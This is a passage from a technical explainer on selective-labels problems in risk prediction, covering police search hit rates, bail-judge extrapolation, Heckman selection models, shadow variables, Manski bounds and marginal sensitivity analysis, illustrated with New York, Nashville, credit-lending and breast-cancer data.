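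Officers who follow Rambachan and Roth's threshold rule would usually violate the condition. An officer who lowers her threshold starts searching people who are riskier than those she still lets go but less risky than those she was already searching. The formula would then estimate the rate among these added people. Chen and colleagues themselves consider the condition too strong for many real settings.

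Without it, the records give only a range. The rate is 9.6% if everyone A let go was innocent and 49.6% if they were all carriers. B's records give a range of 4% to 84%. Because the officers' stops are comparable, the true rate must lie in both ranges, so the analyst takes the higher of the two lower limits and the lower of the two upper limits. In this example that is A's range, but B's records could narrow it if B found many carriers whom A would have missed.

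To train a classifier, Chen and colleagues give each kind of person a label, based on whether the estimated rate is above or below 50%, and a weight, based on how serious a mistake would be. When they have only a range for the rate, they minimize the worst-case error. A range of 10% to 50% gives the label "no contraband" and a weight of 0.8. A range of 30% to 60% gives the same label but a weight of 0.2. For a range of 20% to 80%, the weight is zero, so the model ignores those cases.

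Chen and colleagues tested the method on 10,459 home loans whose repayment outcomes were all known. They simulated ten loan officers with different standards, assigned one to each application at random, and hid the outcomes of the applications those officers rejected. Weighting by recorded features did about as well as making no correction. The new method did better, and its advantage grew as the unrecorded information had more influence on the officers' decisions. The version that uses ranges beat the version that uses the formula, even when the formula's condition held. They suggest the formula did worse because it divides one estimated covariance by another, which is unstable.

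The simulation guaranteed random assignment, so it shows how well the method works when its main assumption is true. The 50% cutoff is also a problem for searches because few kinds of stops have a contraband rate above 50%, so the most accurate classifier would predict "no contraband" for almost everyone. A department that wanted to search at 20% risk would have to change the weights.

### The judge who releases everyone

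Arnold, Dobbie and Hull avoid the further condition by estimating averages for whole groups instead of the risk of each kind of person. Their method begins with an imaginary "supremely lenient" judge who releases nearly all of the defendants randomly assigned to her. However she ranks them, the misconduct rate among those she releases is close to the rate for all defendants, because she detains so few.

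No judge in New York releases every defendant, but some release 85% or more. For each judge, the researchers compare the release rate with the share of released defendants who miss court or are arrested again. They fit a curve through these points, separately for white and Black defendants, and extend it to a release rate of 100%.

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, applied this approach to 595,186 cases and 268 judges. They estimated that 34.6% of white defendants and 43.6% of Black defendants would commit misconduct if released. Among defendants whom judges released, the rates were 27% and 34%. Judges released about 76% of white defendants and 69% of Black defendants, so these rounded figures imply that the people they jailed were riskier, and that roughly 59% and 65% of them would have committed misconduct if released.

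The method's weak point is extending the curve to a search rate of 100%. In the example of the two officers, B has a hit rate of 20% at a search rate of 20%, and A has a hit rate of 16% at a search rate of 60%. A straight line through these points reaches 12% at a search rate of 100%, but the true rate is 14%. The error would be smaller if some officers searched 90% of the people they stopped. Arnold and colleagues had many judges with high release rates and used a flexible curve. They got similar results when they extended it in several other ways.

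Once the group rates are known, measuring discrimination is mostly arithmetic. The file shows how many released defendants in each group did not commit misconduct. Dividing that number by the estimated number of all defendants in the group who would not commit misconduct if released gives the share of safe defendants whom judges released. Using the rounded figures above, that share is about 85% for white defendants and 81% for Black defendants. Arnold and colleagues' full calculation also includes defendants who would have committed misconduct. By their most conservative estimate, judges released white defendants 4.2 percentage points more often than Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. That is about two-thirds of the raw 6.8-point gap in release rates, as noted earlier.

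The same method can test an algorithm. Arnold and colleagues followed Kleinberg's team in training a model on released defendants, and left race out of its features. At the city's average release rate, the model recommended release 7.9 percentage points more often for white defendants than for equally risky Black defendants, compared with a gap of 4.2 points for the judges. This shows that leaving out race is not enough to prevent disparities, though an algorithm might still reduce them if developers add constraints.

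Selective labels had little effect on this measurement. A naive version that used only released defendants gave a gap just 1.2 points lower. But New York's judges release nearly three-quarters of defendants, so most outcomes are recorded. The effect can't be assumed to be as small in North Carolina, where officers searched 4% of the drivers they stopped.

Arnold and colleagues then used the extrapolated averages to build a new prediction model. A conventional linear model with 12 features, trained on released defendants, gave Black defendants scores 2.5 points higher than those of white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. Correcting for selection cut the model's average squared error by about 12.5% but hardly changed the racial gap. The researchers removed the gap by adjusting each feature, such as prior felony convictions, for the racial difference among people with the same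 misconduct potential. The final model had no average racial gap, and its error was 12.1% lower than the conventional model's.

The model and the measurement of its error rely on the same extrapolated averages, so a mistake in the curve would affect both. The adjustment also uses race explicitly, which could create legal liability under American law.

### Whether the assumptions hold for police

All these methods require cases to be assigned to officers or judges at random, or nearly so. Assignment in New York's courts is largely random because defendants arrested at a similar time and place go before whichever judge is on duty. Arnold and colleagues found that judges' caseloads were balanced on every recorded characteristic after accounting for the court and the time. This check can't show that caseloads also match on unrecorded characteristics, but the way courts assign cases makes a mismatch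 unlikely.

Arnold and colleagues list police officers among the decision-makers their approach might cover. But police usually choose whom to stop, so officers create their own caseloads. Suppose officer A mostly stops people who look suspicious, while officer B mostly stops cars with broken taillights. A will search more people than B and find more contraband per stop, even if both would treat any given driver the same way. Contraction would then attribute to the model finds that resulted from A's choice of stops. The instrumental-variable formula would attribute the difference between the two groups of drivers to A's additional searches.

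Some stops are more like court cases, where judges don't choose their defendants. Examples include the Texas speeding stops that Feigenberg and Miller compared by place and time. Calls that a dispatcher sends to the nearest free car might also qualify, if officers don't choose which calls to take. An analyst could check whether the people different officers meet are similar in age, race and reason for the stop. But when officers pick their own stops, the most likely difference is in how suspicious the people looked, and even a perfect match on these features wouldn't rule that out.

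The officer must also affect the label only by deciding whether to search. In bail cases, a judge's release conditions might affect whether a defendant returns to court. In searches, the label depends on how thorough the officer is. If officer A mostly frisks people and officer B mostly searches them fully, some of the difference in their hit rates comes from the search method.

Many studies that compare judges or officers also assume monotonicity, meaning that the stricter decision-maker would act against everyone the more lenient one would act against. For searches, A would have to search everyone B would search. That may be false if B relies on the smell of cannabis and A on nervous behavior. Arnold and colleagues note that this assumption has drawn criticism when applied to judges, and their extrapolation doesn't need it. Contraction can also avoid it when comparing B with the combination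 of A and the model. But the 14% in the example is the hit rate on A's additional searches only if A would search everyone B would search.

This assumption is partly testable. If A would search everyone B would, and their stops are comparable, she can't find contraband on fewer people per 1,000 stops than B does. If A had searched 600 people and found contraband on 30, while B had found it on 40, the formula would give a negative contraband rate, and at least one of the assumptions would have to be wrong. A higher total for A would not confirm that the officers rank people in the same order, because she could find contraband on more people and still miss some B would catch.

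Finally, some decision-makers must search or release enough people to reveal most of the outcomes. Texas troopers at the 90th percentile searched only 3% of drivers, so extending a curve from there to 100% would be guesswork, and contraction could test only models that search at most 3% of drivers. New York's 77% rate of searches and frisks is comparable to the release rates of the city's judges, but it covers only people whom officers had already singled out. The Chicago and Seattle estimate is similarly limited to people whom at least one officer would have arrested.

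## Modelling the unrecorded reasons for a search

Extending a curve from the officers who search most to a search rate of 100% means guessing the curve's shape. Other methods derive the shape from assumptions about how the unrecorded information is distributed and how it affects both the search and the chance of contraband. The analyst then uses the recorded searches to calculate a single estimate for everyone.

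### Heckman's two equations

Heckman's correction has one equation for the decision and one for the outcome. For searches, each stopped person gets a score w for how likely officers are to search them and a score r for how likely they are to be carrying contraband, both based on the recorded features. The errors u and v stand for everything that was not recorded.

S = 1 if w + u > 0

Y = 1 if r + v > 0

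If trembling hands prompt searches and are also more common among people carrying contraband, people with a high u tend to have a high v. Searched people have a high u on average, so they also have a high v on average.

Heckman assumed that u and v together follow a normal distribution, and his outcomes were quantities such as wages, which researchers see only for people who work. Under that assumption, the average v among selected people is a constant multiplied by

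λ = φ(w) / Φ(w),

where φ(w) is the height of the bell curve at w and Φ(w) is the chance of selection. λ is 2.15 when officers search 4% of people, 1.40 at 20%, 0.64 at 60% and 0 when they search everyone. The correction therefore takes two steps. The analyst fits the selection equation to everyone, selected or not, and calculates λ for each selected person. The analyst then runs an ordinary regression of the outcome on the recorded features plus λ. If the coefficient on λ is zero, there was no selection on unrecorded information. For yes-or-no outcomes such as contraband, analysts usually fit the two equations together.

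The method does quite well in one version of the earlier example of officers A and B, who make comparable stops in which 14% of people carry contraband. B searches 20% of people with a hit rate of 20%, and A searches 60% with a hit rate of 16%. The normal model that reproduces these figures gives an overall rate of about 13%. In the second version, A searches the same share of people but has a hit rate of 13.3%, and the model's estimate drops to about 10%, although the true rate is still 14%. The estimate is too low because it relies on the assumption that risk keeps falling as officers search more people. A has left half of the people with the suspicious sign unsearched, so 15% of those she let go are carrying contraband.

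### Normal errors or an excluded variable

Economists who use selection models call an instrument, such as the officer in that example, an excluded variable. In an example from wage studies that Heckman discussed, having children can serve as the excluded variable if it affects whether a woman works but not what an employer would pay her. Without a correction for selection, children can then appear to lower wages in a regression on working women only.

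Without an excluded variable, the same features determine both w and r. The method can then separate λ from the direct effect of those features only through λ's curvature, which is slight. Between search rates of 16% and 84%, a straight line accounts for about 99% of λ's variation. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on the assumption that the errors are normal, which nobody can check for people who were never searched. *Point-Identifying Semiparametric Sample Selection Models with No Excluded Variable* (2025) notes that Heckman's estimators can perform poorly in this situation. It proposes models that give a single answer without normal errors or an excluded variable, but they require other assumptions about selection.

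### Nashville's traffic stops

Khan, Tamer and Yao (2025), in *Inference on High Dimensional Selective Labeling Models*, keep the two equations and the excluded variable but drop the assumption of a normal distribution. Their method first estimates the search score from all stops. Then, using only searched people, it estimates the hit rate as a flexible function of the search score and the contraband score. It adjusts the weights in the contraband score to fit this function better, re-estimates the function, and repeats until the results settle. The method allows for selection by letting two people with the same contraband score have different hit rates if their search scores differ.

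In simulations with heavily skewed errors and 100,000 cases, the total bias across all coefficients was 0.05 for Khan and colleagues' method, compared with 0.16 and 0.39 for two estimators that assume normal errors. When the errors were normal, the best of the normal estimators was slightly more accurate. One normal estimator also did better in a case with uniformly distributed errors, with a total error of 0.28 against 0.32, although Khan and colleagues write that their method always had the smaller total error when the normal assumption was wrong.

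They applied the method to 2.6 million traffic stops in Nashville. Officers searched 4.2% of the drivers and found contraband in about a fifth of the searches. The excluded variable was the police precinct. These are some of the estimated coefficients, with Hispanic drivers as the reference group for race:

| | Search equation | Contraband equation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black | 0.08 | 2.61 |
| White | −0.32 | 2.54 |
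| Female | −0.56 | −0.35 |
| Age | −0.02 | −0.05 |

Other things equal, officers were most likely to search Black drivers and least likely to search white drivers. They were less likely to search women than men, and women were less likely to be carrying contraband. Khan and colleagues conclude that the hit rate does not differ across races, based on the nearly identical coefficients for Black and white drivers in the second column.

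The table doesn't support that conclusion. The coefficients of 2.61 and 2.54 are both measured relative to Hispanic drivers, who therefore have a much lower contraband score. The gap is about two and a half times the effect of an investigative stop, which Khan and colleagues set to 1 to fix the scale. Uncorrected records from the Stanford Open Policing Project, which also supplied the Nashville file, show the same pattern, with hit rates typically similar for Black and white drivers and lower for Hispanic drivers.

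In the model, the second column gives the chance that a stopped driver is carrying contraband, whether or not officers search the car, so it is not a hit rate. If Black and white drivers are equally likely to be carrying contraband but officers search Black drivers more, the hit rate for Black drivers should be lower, as long as officers' unrecorded information helps them predict who is carrying it. Equal coefficients in the contraband equation and a higher coefficient for Black drivers in the search equation would therefore be evidence that officers apply a lower threshold to Black drivers.

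This approach depends on the precinct being a valid excluded variable, which means it must have no relation to contraband once the model accounts for the driver's age, race and sex and the reason for the stop. *An Analysis of the Metropolitan Nashville Police Department’s Traffic Stop Practices* (Chohlas-Wood, Goel and colleagues, 2018) found that the city's police concentrated traffic stops in high-crime neighborhoods. Drivers there probably carry drugs or weapons at a different rate from similar drivers elsewhere.

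Suppose officer A works in a higher-crime precinct than officer B and searches three times as many people, but both find contraband in 20% of their searches. The model would attribute the equal hit rates to a lack of selection and put the contraband rate at 20% in both precincts, when the rate in B's precinct is 14%. The method also assumes that the errors are unrelated to every recorded feature, which rules out the possibility, raised earlier, that nervousness is more common or less informative in one group.

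A smaller problem with the table is that it marks the search coefficient for one precinct as highly significant, although the coefficient is only a third of its standard error.

### Known prevalence and expert decisions

Balachandar and colleagues use outside knowledge instead of an excluded variable. Their model gives each patient a risk score made up of recorded features and unrecorded information U:

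risk = Xβ + U

The chance that a doctor orders a test depends on

α × risk + Xβ_Δ,

where α measures how steeply testing rises with risk. The term Xβ_Δ covers anything else that affects testing, such as screening policy or prejudice. The model is Bayesian, so the result is a range of plausible values for each unknown, narrowed by the data.

With a yes-or-no diagnosis, the data aren't enough to separate how strongly doctors respond to risk from how much of the risk is unrecorded. Two constraints help. The first, the prevalence constraint, fixes the average risk in the whole population at a known figure. In the thousand stops, this would be enough to work out the rate of carrying among people who weren't searched. If the department somehow knew that 12% of the people it stopped were carrying contraband, the 80 finds among 200 searches would leave 40 carriers among the other 800 people, or 5%.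 But the answer is sensitive to the prevalence figure. A prevalence of 10% would imply 2.5% among the unsearched, and 15% would imply 8.75%.

The expertise constraint assumes that some recorded features affect testing only through risk. A woman's height, for example, may be related to her risk of breast cancer, but at a given level of risk it shouldn't affect whether her doctor orders a mammogram. Comparing how much such a feature changes testing with how much it changes disease shows how strongly doctors respond to risk. β_Δ then captures any additional effect of race on testing. Rambachan and Roth's model of policing makes the same assumption about every feature except race.

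Balachandar and colleagues prove that, on average, fixing one of the model's unknowns at a value consistent with the data can't make the estimates of the others less precise. On 200 simulated datasets, both constraints generally made the estimates more precise and more accurate. This is somewhat reassuring, but the constraints in these simulations were correct by design.

### Breast cancer in younger women

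The UK Biobank women described earlier were a good test case because doctors in Britain rarely screen women under 50, and those who are tested are likely to be unusual. Balachandar and colleagues gave the model seven features, such as genetic risk and a previous biopsy, along with the women's age. They set the prevalence constraint to the published rate of 2% and applied the expertise constraint to height, previous biopsy and age at first period. They did not constrain the effects of race, deprivation, genetic risk and age on testing, because these could affect access to a mammogram at any level of risk.

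The model had no diagnoses from untested women to learn from, so its predictions for them are the most interesting check. Some of these women returned for a later visit, so it was possible to find out who had since developed cancer. Among the fifth with the highest predicted risk, 4.1% had, compared with 1.6% of the lowest fifth. The AUC was 0.63, the same as for tested women and similar to that of established breast cancer models with similar features. Women who return may differ from those who don't, and the check mainly tests how well the model ranks patients. The overall level of risk came from the constraint.

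The model also estimated higher unrecorded risk for women with a family history of breast cancer, even though the researchers had withheld family history from it. Of the women in the fifth with the highest estimated unrecorded risk, 15.6% had such a history, compared with 7.5% in the lowest fifth. The model's estimates also indicated that women at high genetic risk were tested less than their risk warranted, probably because their doctors did not have the genetic results.

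Without the prevalence constraint, the model estimated that cancer risk rises and then falls with age among women under 45, which contradicts medical evidence. This pattern appears among the tested women because the youngest of them had particular reasons for a mammogram. The constraint prevented the model from assigning high risk to a large share of the untested women, and the estimated risk then rose with age, consistent with the medical evidence.

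Cancer statistics cover the whole population, including women who were never screened. Police have no equivalent figure for how many drivers carry contraband. The expertise constraint is also harder to defend for searches, because the usual question is whether officers are responding to risk or to something else.

### The DCEM algorithm

*From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* calls its algorithm for disparate censorship, described earlier, Disparate Censorship Expectation-Maximization (DCEM). The expectation step fills in labels for untested patients, and the maximization step retrains the disease model on everyone's labels. Before the first round, DCEM also trains a second model, on all patients, to predict each one's chance of being tested from their recorded features and group. Retraining then applies two penalties, one for departing from the labels and one based on the predicted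 chance of testing.

The second penalty uses the fact that a positive result is recorded only if the patient is ill and a doctor orders the test. The probability of a recorded positive is therefore the predicted risk multiplied by the chance of a test. Untested patients have no recorded positive, so their penalty grows with this probability. For an untested patient whose current label is 40%, the two penalties together favor a prediction of about 38% if the chance of a test was 20%, and about 30% if it was 90%.

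The algorithm is designed to rank patients, and its scores shouldn't be read as probabilities, because the second penalty also counts each positive result twice. In the original thousand stops, the algorithm would give everyone a score of about 49%, when the true rate is 12%.

DCEM assumes that outcomes are missing at random. It models in detail who gets tested, but unlike Heckman's correction, it has no term for a doctor's unrecorded reasons for testing a patient.

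The paper compares DCEM with eight alternatives, including methods designed for mislabeled data and for datasets in which only positive labels are reliable. In the main simulation, the group that was half as likely to be ill was twice as likely to be tested. When the researchers varied how features related to disease, DCEM had an AUC of 0.768 in the worst case, and the next best method, training on tested patients alone, had 0.623. At very low testing rates, every method did badly at treating groups equally. At high rates, training on tested patients was good enough.

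The hospital results were more mixed. DCEM was best at ranking sepsis patients, but its typical gap in ranking quality between Black and white patients was 0.105. Three alternative methods had smaller gaps of 0.070 to 0.088, although one of those methods ranked patients worse than chance.

### Shadow variables

An excluded variable such as the officer should affect searches but have no effect of its own on contraband. A shadow variable, by contrast, is recorded for everyone and predicts contraband, but is unrelated to the search once the analyst accounts for whether the person had contraband and for the other recorded features.

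Suppose that at each of the original thousand stops, officers swab the steering wheel for drug residue and send the swab to a laboratory. The results take a week, so the officer cannot know them when deciding whether to search. Suppose also that residue is as common among carriers who show the suspicious sign as among carriers who do not, and as common among innocent people who show the sign as among innocent people who do not.

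| | People | Positive swabs | Share positive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Searched, carrying contraband | 80 | 60 | 75% |
| Searched, not carrying | 120 | 12 | 10% |
| Not searched | 800 | 106 | 13.25% |

The searches show that 75% of carriers and 10% of other people test positive, and by assumption the same holds for people who weren't searched. If x is the share of carriers among those 800 people, then

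0.75x + 0.10(1 − x) = 0.1325,

so x is 5%, the figure that was missing from the file. The calculation works even though the officer's reasons for searching remain unrecorded.

The method needs a swab that is good at telling carriers from other people. Suppose 12% of carriers and 10% of everyone else tested positive. If 10.1% of unsearched people tested positive, an error of one percentage point in that figure would shift the estimate of x, the share of carriers among them, by 50 points. With the better swab, the same error would shift it by about 1.5 points. Statisticians call a swab's ability to separate the two groups its relevance, and they have usually treated relevance as something a shadow variable either has or lacks. *The price of a weak shadow variable* shows that as relevance shrinks toward zero, the range of answers compatible with the data widens without limit, and that the usual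 standard errors can still look reasonable when this happens.

### The German bank's missing variable

The paper's case study is the German bank described earlier, where reject inference has to estimate outcomes for more than half of the 9,780 applicants. A 2013 study co-written by the same author had corrected for the missing outcomes using a shadow variable, the number of months an applicant had lived at their current address. This choice seemed reasonable because it was the characteristic least related to acceptance.

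The reanalysis reproduced the original estimates almost exactly, then found that time at the address barely predicts default. It scores 0.33 on a scale where researchers usually want at least 10. The original study had estimated that, among applicants with the same recorded characteristics, the odds of acceptance were 939 times higher for a good borrower than for a bad one. The reanalysis gives a 95% range of 1.6 to about 630,000 times, and the 99% range has no lower limit. The paper cautions that it has not proved these ranges have the stated coverage, but their width is a fair indication of how little the data reveal about the bank's unrecorded reasons.

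No other characteristic would have worked better. The bank recorded 13, and the four that could plausibly be unrelated to its decision all score 3.0 or less for predicting default. Only the credit bureau score exceeds the standard threshold of 10, but the bank used it to choose borrowers.

The paper proves that this is to be expected when a lender accepts applicants according to a score built to predict default. Any characteristic that changes the score also changes the chance of acceptance, which disqualifies it as a shadow variable. The score ignores a characteristic only if it doesn't help predict default, in which case it is of little use to the analyst, or if it predicts default in a way the score can't represent. For example, if the youngest and oldest applicants both default more often, a score that can only rise or fall steadily with age may ignore age, even though age is informative.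 A characteristic that the score can use even partly is still disqualified.

Officers don't build a statistical score, so the proof does not apply to them directly. A recorded feature that predicts contraband but that officers overlook could serve as a shadow variable, and the evidence that many judges make systematic prediction mistakes suggests that such features may exist. But an analyst would have to show that officers overlook the feature, and checking this directly would require the missing outcomes. Information that arrives after the decision, like the swab result, would be easier to defend as a shadow variable.

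### Better models of rejected applicants

Most reject inference does not use a shadow variable. A more common approach is to infer labels for rejected applicants with machine learning, as two studies do. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) has a model label rejected applicants and then retrains on those labels, using different training rules for the labeling and the final model. *Deep Generative Models for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) treats each rejected applicant's repayment as unknown and includes both possible outcomes in its calculations. Each reports better results than earlier methods.

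These methods still use only the recorded features of rejected applicants. They can make better use of those features, which may explain the modest gains on Monedo's randomly approved loans, but they can't recover what a loan officer noticed and left off the form. Repeated retraining on inferred labels can also do harm, as in the study where accuracy rose while recall collapsed.

Many rejected applicants are also unlike anyone the lender accepted. The German bank accepted 63.4% of existing customers but only 6.5% of new ones, so a few accepted applicants have to represent many rejected ones. One of them represents 307 applicants when the analyst weights by the recorded features. Under the original study's estimate of how the bank chose applicants, the 9,780 applications provide about as much information as a simple random sample of 154.

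LendingClub, an American online lender, published its rejected applications as well as its loans. *Hidden Tails* (2026) examined 390,644 applications from 2012, which led to 53,367 loans. About 46% of the applicants had a credit score below 660, and none of them received a loan. The amount recorded for a loan may have been reduced by the lender's credit department, while the amount recorded for a rejected application is what the applicant asked for.

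Even a perfect shadow variable would not help with applicants below 660, because the method has to learn how the variable relates to default from similar people who received a loan.

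## Bounding the risk of people who were never searched

An analyst can use a shadow variable or an excluded variable to estimate a single rate for unsearched people, but only under an assumption that the records can't confirm. An analyst who doesn't trust any such assumption can still calculate the range of rates consistent with the records, then check how much that range narrows under weaker assumptions.

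### The range without assumptions

In the original thousand stops, officers searched 200 people and found contraband on 80. If none of the other 800 were carrying anything, the rate for everyone is 8%. If all of them were, it is 88%. In symbols, the lower limit is

P(S=1 | x) × P(Y=1 | x, S=1),

and the upper limit is that figure plus P(S=0 | x). These are the worst-case bounds that Charles Manski derived in *Anatomy of the Selection Problem* (1989).

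The range is as wide as the share of people officers did not search, here 80 points, and more stops of the same kind would not narrow it. North Carolina's officers searched 4.1% of stopped drivers with a hit rate of 29%, so the rate among all stopped drivers could be anywhere from 1% to 97%. New York's officers searched or frisked 77% of the people they stopped, so the range there is only 23 points wide.

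A 1988 draft of Manski's *Anatomy of the Selection Problem* uses a study of homeless people in Minneapolis as an example. Researchers interviewed 106 men and found 64 of them again six months later, 21 of whom had a home. The share of all 106 with a home was therefore between 20% and 59%. They also interviewed 31 women and found 14 again, 3 of whom had a home, so the share for women was between 10% and 65%. An analyst who assumed that outcomes were missing at random would report 33% for men and 21% for women, but the ranges overlap, so either group could have done better.

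Many researchers prefer a single estimate to a range. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) attributes this to the scientific community and the public rewarding definite answers. Manski calls the temptation "the lure of incredible certitude" and argues that conclusions based on weak assumptions can win wider agreement.

### Assuming that unsearched people are no riskier

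One weak assumption is that, among people with the same recorded features, those whom officers let go carry contraband no more often than those they searched:

P(Y=1 | x, S=0) ≤ P(Y=1 | x, S=1).

The upper limit then falls to the hit rate, and the range for the thousand stops narrows from 8–88% to 8–40%.

The assumption holds automatically if officers search everyone above some level of risk, as in Rambachan and Roth's model. It also holds if their hunches are no better than chance. It fails if their hunches are misleading. The officer suspicious of hooded sweatshirts had a hit rate of 5% in her 200 searches, so her records would give a range of 1% to 5%, when the true rate was 12%. The assumption is also doubtful for consent searches, because people with something to hide may refuse.

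Records from several officers can sometimes refute the assumption. Suppose one officer's hit rate is 20%. Under the assumption, at most 20% of all the people she stops carry contraband. If a colleague with comparable stops finds contraband on 220 people per 1,000 stops, at least 22% of the people stopped carry it, so the assumption is wrong for the first officer.

In bail cases the inequality reverses, with jailed defendants assumed to be at least as risky as released ones. Under that assumption, figures from Arnold, Dobbie and Hull's study of New York judges imply a misconduct rate between 27% and 45% for all white defendants and between 34% and 54% for all Black defendants. The study's extrapolated estimates, 34.6% and 43.6%, fall near the middle of these ranges. But the ranges overlap, so they alone don't establish which group had the higher rate.

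### The marginal sensitivity model

The marginal sensitivity model, which the statistician Zhiqiang Tan proposed in 2006, covers the ground between missing at random and no assumption at all. Its parameter Γ (gamma) is the largest factor by which unrecorded information could have raised or lowered someone's odds of a search, compared with the odds for everyone with the same recorded features:

1/Γ ≤ [P(S=1 | x, u) / P(S=0 | x, u)] ÷ [P(S=1 | x) / P(S=0 | x)] ≤ Γ.

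When Γ is 1, unrecorded information had no influence on who was searched, and outcomes are missing at random. As Γ grows without limit, the bounds widen to the worst case. *Sensitivity Analysis for Linear Estimators* (2023) treats these as the two extremes of one family of assumptions.

In an earlier example, less consistent officers searched 90% of people with the sign, 10% of people without it, and 26% overall. The odds of a search were 9 to 1 for people with the sign and about 0.35 to 1 for everyone, so Γ must be about 26 to describe these officers.

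Limiting the odds of a search also limits how different searched and unsearched people can be. In the original thousand stops, carriers make up 40% of the people searched, so they must make up at least 40%/Γ of the people not searched. Innocent people make up 60% of the people searched, and therefore at least 60%/Γ of the rest. If Γ is 2, between 20% and 70% of unsearched people are carriers. (A further limit, that no group's share can be more than Γ times larger, matters here only when Γ is below 1.5.)

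| Γ | Carriers among unsearched people | Rate for all 1,000 | Rate for all 1,000 if unsearched people are no riskier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 20% to 70% | 24% to 64% | 24% to 40% |
| 4 | 10% to 85% | 16% to 76% | 16% to 40% |
| 8 | 5% to 93% | 12% to 82% | 12% to 40% |
| No limit | 0% to 100% | 8% to 88% | 8% to 40% |

*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends reporting results this way so that readers can see how much each assumption contributes. Here the range includes the true rate of 12% only when Γ reaches 8, so an analyst who considered 4 a generous upper limit would have excluded the true rate.

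Γ doesn't narrow the range of possible risk for people whom officers never search. A group with no searches has no hit rate to divide by Γ, so its risk could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

### Bounding a model's errors

A range for the true rate also gives a range for a model's error. If a model predicts s for people whose true rate is p, its average squared error is

s² + (1 − 2s) × p.

For predictions below 50%, the error grows with the true rate p, so it is largest at the top of the range. Suppose the true rate in the thousand stops is between 8% and 40%. The earlier model that predicts 40% for everyone then has an error between 0.176 and 0.240, and the one that predicts 12% has an error between 0.075 and 0.318.

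These ranges overlap, but the unknown p is the same for both models, so it is better to compare them directly. The 12% model is more accurate whenever the true rate is below 26%. On searched people alone, the 40% model looks better. Under the marginal sensitivity model, the 40% model is certain to be better only while Γ stays below about 1.8, which is called the conclusion's breakdown value.

Rambachan and colleagues worked out such ranges for many measures of performance. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* extends the approach to the trade-off between fairness and accuracy. The share of carriers that a model catches is harder to bound than squared error because the total number of carriers is also unknown, so Rambachan and colleagues treat it as an optimization problem. They also limit outcomes instead of search decisions, because they argue that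 it is hard to reason about how unrecorded information swayed past judges, doctors or managers. They assume that the outcome rate among unselected people lies between two chosen multiples of the rate among selected people with the same features.

They applied the method to 372,346 personal loan applications to Commonwealth Bank of Australia from 2017 to 2019. About a third became loans, and 2.0% of those defaulted within five months. The bank rejected some of the other applications, and some applicants turned down its offer, perhaps because another lender made a better one. The researchers assumed that applicants who didn't end up with a loan were between one and Γ times as likely to default as similar borrowers.

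- With Γ at 2, the average squared error of a standard credit score was between 0.138 and 0.182, compared with 0.143 if outcomes were missing at random.
- With Γ at 1.5, the score's AUC was between 0.575 and 0.705, compared with 0.637.
- The score's error was 24% larger for applicants with below-median incomes than for the rest (0.169 against 0.136). The ranges for the two groups began to overlap when Γ reached 1.69.
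- The researchers also built a score from the upper limit of each applicant's risk, with Γ at 2. If the bank lent only to the safest third of applicants, switching to this score would change the decision on 10.1% of applications.

The error figures are oddly high. A model that predicted no defaults would have an error of 0.02 on loans with a 2% default rate, so either the credit score greatly overstates risk or the test sample contains extra defaults. The income comparison also depends on the measure, because the score's AUC was almost the same for both groups.

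### Training for the worst case

A developer can also build the uncertainty into training. *Learning Risk Scores Robust to Unobserved Confounders* (Edmonds, Ye and colleagues, 2026) considers agencies that decide who gets scarce help, such as housing. Caseworkers learn things in conversation that never reach the file, and agencies see the outcome without help only for people who did not get help. Those people correspond to the searched people in police data.

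If someone's estimated chance of going without help is 20%, ordinary weighting gives that person a weight of 5. Under the marginal sensitivity model with Γ at 2, the correct weight could be anywhere from 3 to 9. Edmonds and colleagues choose the score's coefficients β to do as well as possible under the least favorable weights:

maximize over β the minimum over w of Σ wᵢ log P_β(yᵢ | xᵢ).

Two further conditions keep the worst case realistic. The weighted people must resemble the whole population in their recorded features, or the method would guard against populations that don't exist. Caseworkers must also have used their unrecorded information, on average, to direct help toward people in greater need. The researchers call this condition historical rationality, and it corresponds to the assumption that unsearched people are no riskier than searched ones.

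Edmonds and colleagues ran semi-synthetic tests on 15 public datasets, on subjects from credit card defaults to wine quality, in which every outcome is known. They simulated who got help, making it depend partly on the outcome. When this dependence was of medium strength, among people with the same recorded features, the odds of going without help were about 7 times higher for those who would do well than for those who would do badly. At high strength, they were about 55 times higher. The table gives calibration error, the average gap between predicted and actual rates. For the two robust methods, it shows the best result among four values of Γ.

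| Influence of unrecorded information | None | Medium | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doubly robust method | 0.066 | 0.139 | 0.235 |
| Earlier robust method, without the two conditions | 0.094 | 0.132 | 0.163 |
| Edmonds and colleagues' method | 0.074 | 0.119 | 0.167 |

The headline results are a calibration error up to 28.9% lower than with standard methods and up to 9.8% lower than with the best rival. The 28.9% comes from the last column, where every method did poorly and the earlier robust method was slightly better calibrated than the new one. By the measure used in training, the new method's score there was barely better than predicting 50% for everyone. The 9.8% comes from the middle column, which is the stronger evidence for the method. The first column shows how much the protection worsens performance when nothing is hidden.

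The historical rationality condition can make calibration worse. In another test, past decision-makers always used the unrecorded information backwards, directing help away from those who needed it most. Calibration error was 0.149 with the condition and 0.111 without it. When decision-makers used the unrecorded information backwards about half the time, the standard methods did best, because it had become noise.

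### Tail risk at LendingClub

An average can hide a model's worst mistakes, which may fall on the people whose outcomes are missing. In *Hidden Tails*, El Mustapha Mansouri bounds the average loss among the worst 5% of predictions. Γ here limits the odds of the outcome. If p₁ is the default rate among accepted applicants and p₀ the rate among similar rejected ones, then

1/Γ ≤ [p₀ / (1 − p₀)] ÷ [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] ≤ Γ.

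The LendingClub records for 2012 contain 53,367 loans, of which 8,644 defaulted, and 337,277 rejected applications. Mansouri compared three models by their average squared error on the worst 5% of predictions:

| Model | Accepted applicants only | All applicants, Γ = 1 | All applicants, Γ = 2 | All applicants, Γ = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boosted decision trees | 0.795 | 0.733 | 0.703–0.759 | 0.682–0.773 |
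| Logistic regression | 0.801 | 0.805 | 0.770–0.831 | 0.745–0.843 |
| Logistic regression, defaults counted twice | 0.661 | 0.813 | 0.782–0.833 | 0.757–0.841 |
| 50% for everyone | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

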